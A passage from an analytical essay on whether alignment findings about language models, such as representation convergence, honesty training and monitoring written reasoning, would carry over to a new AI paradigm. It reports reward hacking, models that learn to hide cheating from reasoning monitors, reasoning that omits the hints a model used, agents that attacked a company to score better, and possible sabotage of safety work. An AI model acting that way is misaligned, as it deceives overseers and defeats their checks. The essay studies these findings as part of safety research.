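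where k is the number of neighbours and n the number of items. With ten neighbours among 1,000 items it is only 1 per cent, so size distorts this measure much less. The networks did not agree on how far apart the neighbours are. A translator could therefore learn that an unfamiliar system groups candles with stoves, but could not simply lay one network's map over the other's.

A study of world models is closer to the case of a successor paradigm. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained systems to predict the results of actions in five simulated environments. The systems shared the same predictor design, but each used one of several ready-made image encoders. When the encoder was a transformer, the predictors generally grew more alike with training. Their similarity usually fell at first and then recovered, so they didn't just inherit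 it from the encoders. In several cases the researchers could join part of one predictor to part of another with a small adapter, and the combination still planned about as well.

The predictor with an older, convolutional encoder did not converge with the rest. Li and colleagues conclude that architecture "imposes a strong constraint" on what a system learns. The predictor may also just have been a worse model, since it succeeded at a pushing task 26 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the reference model. Either way, changing one component was enough to prevent convergence, and a new paradigm would change much more.

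*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) says it is unclear how far the hypothesis holds, but that most results find that models trained for similar tasks sometimes converge to some extent. Brain-like AI would have a very different task from predicting text. Still, *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) cites systematic matches between stages of processing in the cortex and layers of artificial networks, so the representations in brain-like AI might not be completely different from those in today's models. A rough translator seems plausible for LeCun's world models and possible for brain-like AI, but one good enough to rule out a hidden plan would need much more than shared neighbours.

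### Training for dishonesty and honesty

Researchers also deliberately train models to misbehave to study the result. In one experiment Hua describes, a model learns a hidden objective and investigators try to discover what it is. In another, researchers give a model tasks with flawed scoring and study how learning to exploit the flaws affects the rest of its behaviour.

These experiments could be run on almost any successor, because they need only a system that developers can train towards a chosen behaviour. Hua thinks researchers could repeat most of the recent experiments, perhaps with the same flawed tasks. The old results might not carry over, though, because the new system might generalise differently from the same training. Even in language models, faults that researchers put in on purpose may not resemble those that arise by accident.

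In November 2025, Anthropic reported that steps to reduce reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) also reduced deception and sabotage. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) describes how Vie McCoy, an OpenAI employee, took this as serious evidence that alignment is solvable, though it is less optimistic itself. A language model may connect cheating with sabotage because characters in human writing who do one often do the other. If so, an agent trained without human text might cheat without becoming malicious, and stopping its cheating might not make it more honest. Researchers could check by rewarding one kind of cheating in such an agent, then looking for other kinds of misconduct.

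Honesty training is less certain to carry over. One version asks a model, at the end of a task, to confess anything it did wrong, and Hua finds it plausible that this would work in a different kind of AI. That AI would need a language to confess in, which rules out a bare world model but not one connected to a language model. It would also have to learn "don't do bad things" rather than "don't get caught". Byrnes argues that a reward based on what a judge can see is consistent with both lessons, and he thinks a reward-driven agent would learn the second. A language model starts with human examples of sincere confession, which may be why such training works as well as it does.

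### Reading a model's reasoning

Hua's clearest example of research that would not transfer is the study of written reasoning. A person or another AI can check a reasoning model's written reasoning for signs of cheating, but they can't do this with a system that doesn't reason in text.

The discussion under Ruthenis's essay anticipated much of what followed. One commenter called faithful written reasoning probably their favourite alignment strategy but gave three reasons to doubt that it would last:

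- Models might score better in training if they sometimes hid their thoughts.
- Companies would probably reward or punish the reasoning as well as the answer, which teaches a model to write what its judges like.
- Having to think in words is inefficient, and researchers were already working on designs that don't.

The first two worries proved realistic in 2025. OpenAI's researchers found that a second model could catch a reasoning model cheating on programming tasks by reading its reasoning, which often included an explicit plan to cheat. When they penalised such plans, the model learned to cheat without writing them down. Anthropic gave models hints to the answers of test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Written reasoning was therefore useful for catching misbehaviour, but reasoning that showed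 no misbehaviour was weak evidence that there had been none.

By late 2026 the leading models still reasoned in text, though not always in ordinary prose. GPT-6 Astra, for example, reasoned about the ARC-AGI-3 games in its own notation. It also did nearly as well at those games with its reasoning effort set to "none". It may have worked some things out in the text it wrote along with its moves, but the result suggests that a model can do demanding work with little written reasoning. Greenblatt hoped that models would have to plot in words, and this result makes that less likely.

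Relying on readable reasoning is also risky without a new paradigm, because developers could let a language model pass hidden numbers instead of words from one step to the next. A commenter suggested in 2023 that governments ban this for models above a certain size while few companies had invested in it. A JEPA planner would have no written reasoning, but its developers could inspect the actions it considered and the results it predicted. Researchers already restart a language model's reasoning from a chosen point many times to see which steps affect the outcome, and Hua suggests that this technique might have an equivalent in other systems. Researchers could do the same with a planner's intermediate steps.

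### Which findings to expect again

It would be inconsistent to dismiss a language model's good behavior as a product of its training but treat all of its faults as facts about AI in general. For each finding, we have to ask what probably causes it and whether a new kind of AI would share that cause.

| Finding in language models | Probable cause | In an agent trained only by reward, without human text |
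|---|---|---|
| Mostly helpful, with no hidden motive | Imitation of people | No reason to expect it |
| Invents book titles and other facts | Continues text plausibly | Not in this form |
| Exploits flaws in scoring | Reward differs from what developers wanted | Expect it |
| Cheating leads to deception and sabotage | Perhaps associations in human text | Unknown |
| Hides misbehaviour that judges punish | Judges reward what they can see | Expect it if developers train it this way |

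The third row has the best support, because the same fault has appeared in systems built with very different methods. Before language models, a program called PlayFun learned to pause Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Reasoning models have cheated on programming tasks, and OpenAI's agents attacked a company to do better on a test. These systems have little in common except that each was pursuing a score. Sutton's agent would also pursue a score, and so would LeCun's planner, which minimises a cost function.

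A forecaster can express this as a probability. Let s be the chance that a successor shares the cause of a finding. Let a be the chance that the finding recurs if it does, and b the chance of the same behaviour for some other reason if it doesn't. Then

P(finding recurs) = s·a + (1 − s)·b

Suppose a is 0.9 and b is 0.3. For an unknown successor, s might be 0.2 for good behaviour learned by imitation, which gives 0.42, and 0.9 for exploiting flaws in scoring, which gives 0.84. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how someone can reasonably be more worried by today's bad findings than reassured by the good ones. The difference would shrink for a successor like Marcus's hybrid, which might contain a language model and inherit both behaviours.

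Good behaviour in language models could also matter even if their successor does not share it. If the models help to build the successor, as the AI Futures Project expects them to help with all AI research, dishonest ones could sabotage safety work or pass on their own aims. Hua adds that, besides having honest intentions, the models would have to do their best on work that nobody can easily check and avoid declaring the new system safe too soon. Epoch AI's finding that models prefer their own output to better work by people is therefore a concern for safety as well as for research. Unlike most findings about language models, it would matter most while they were designing their successor.
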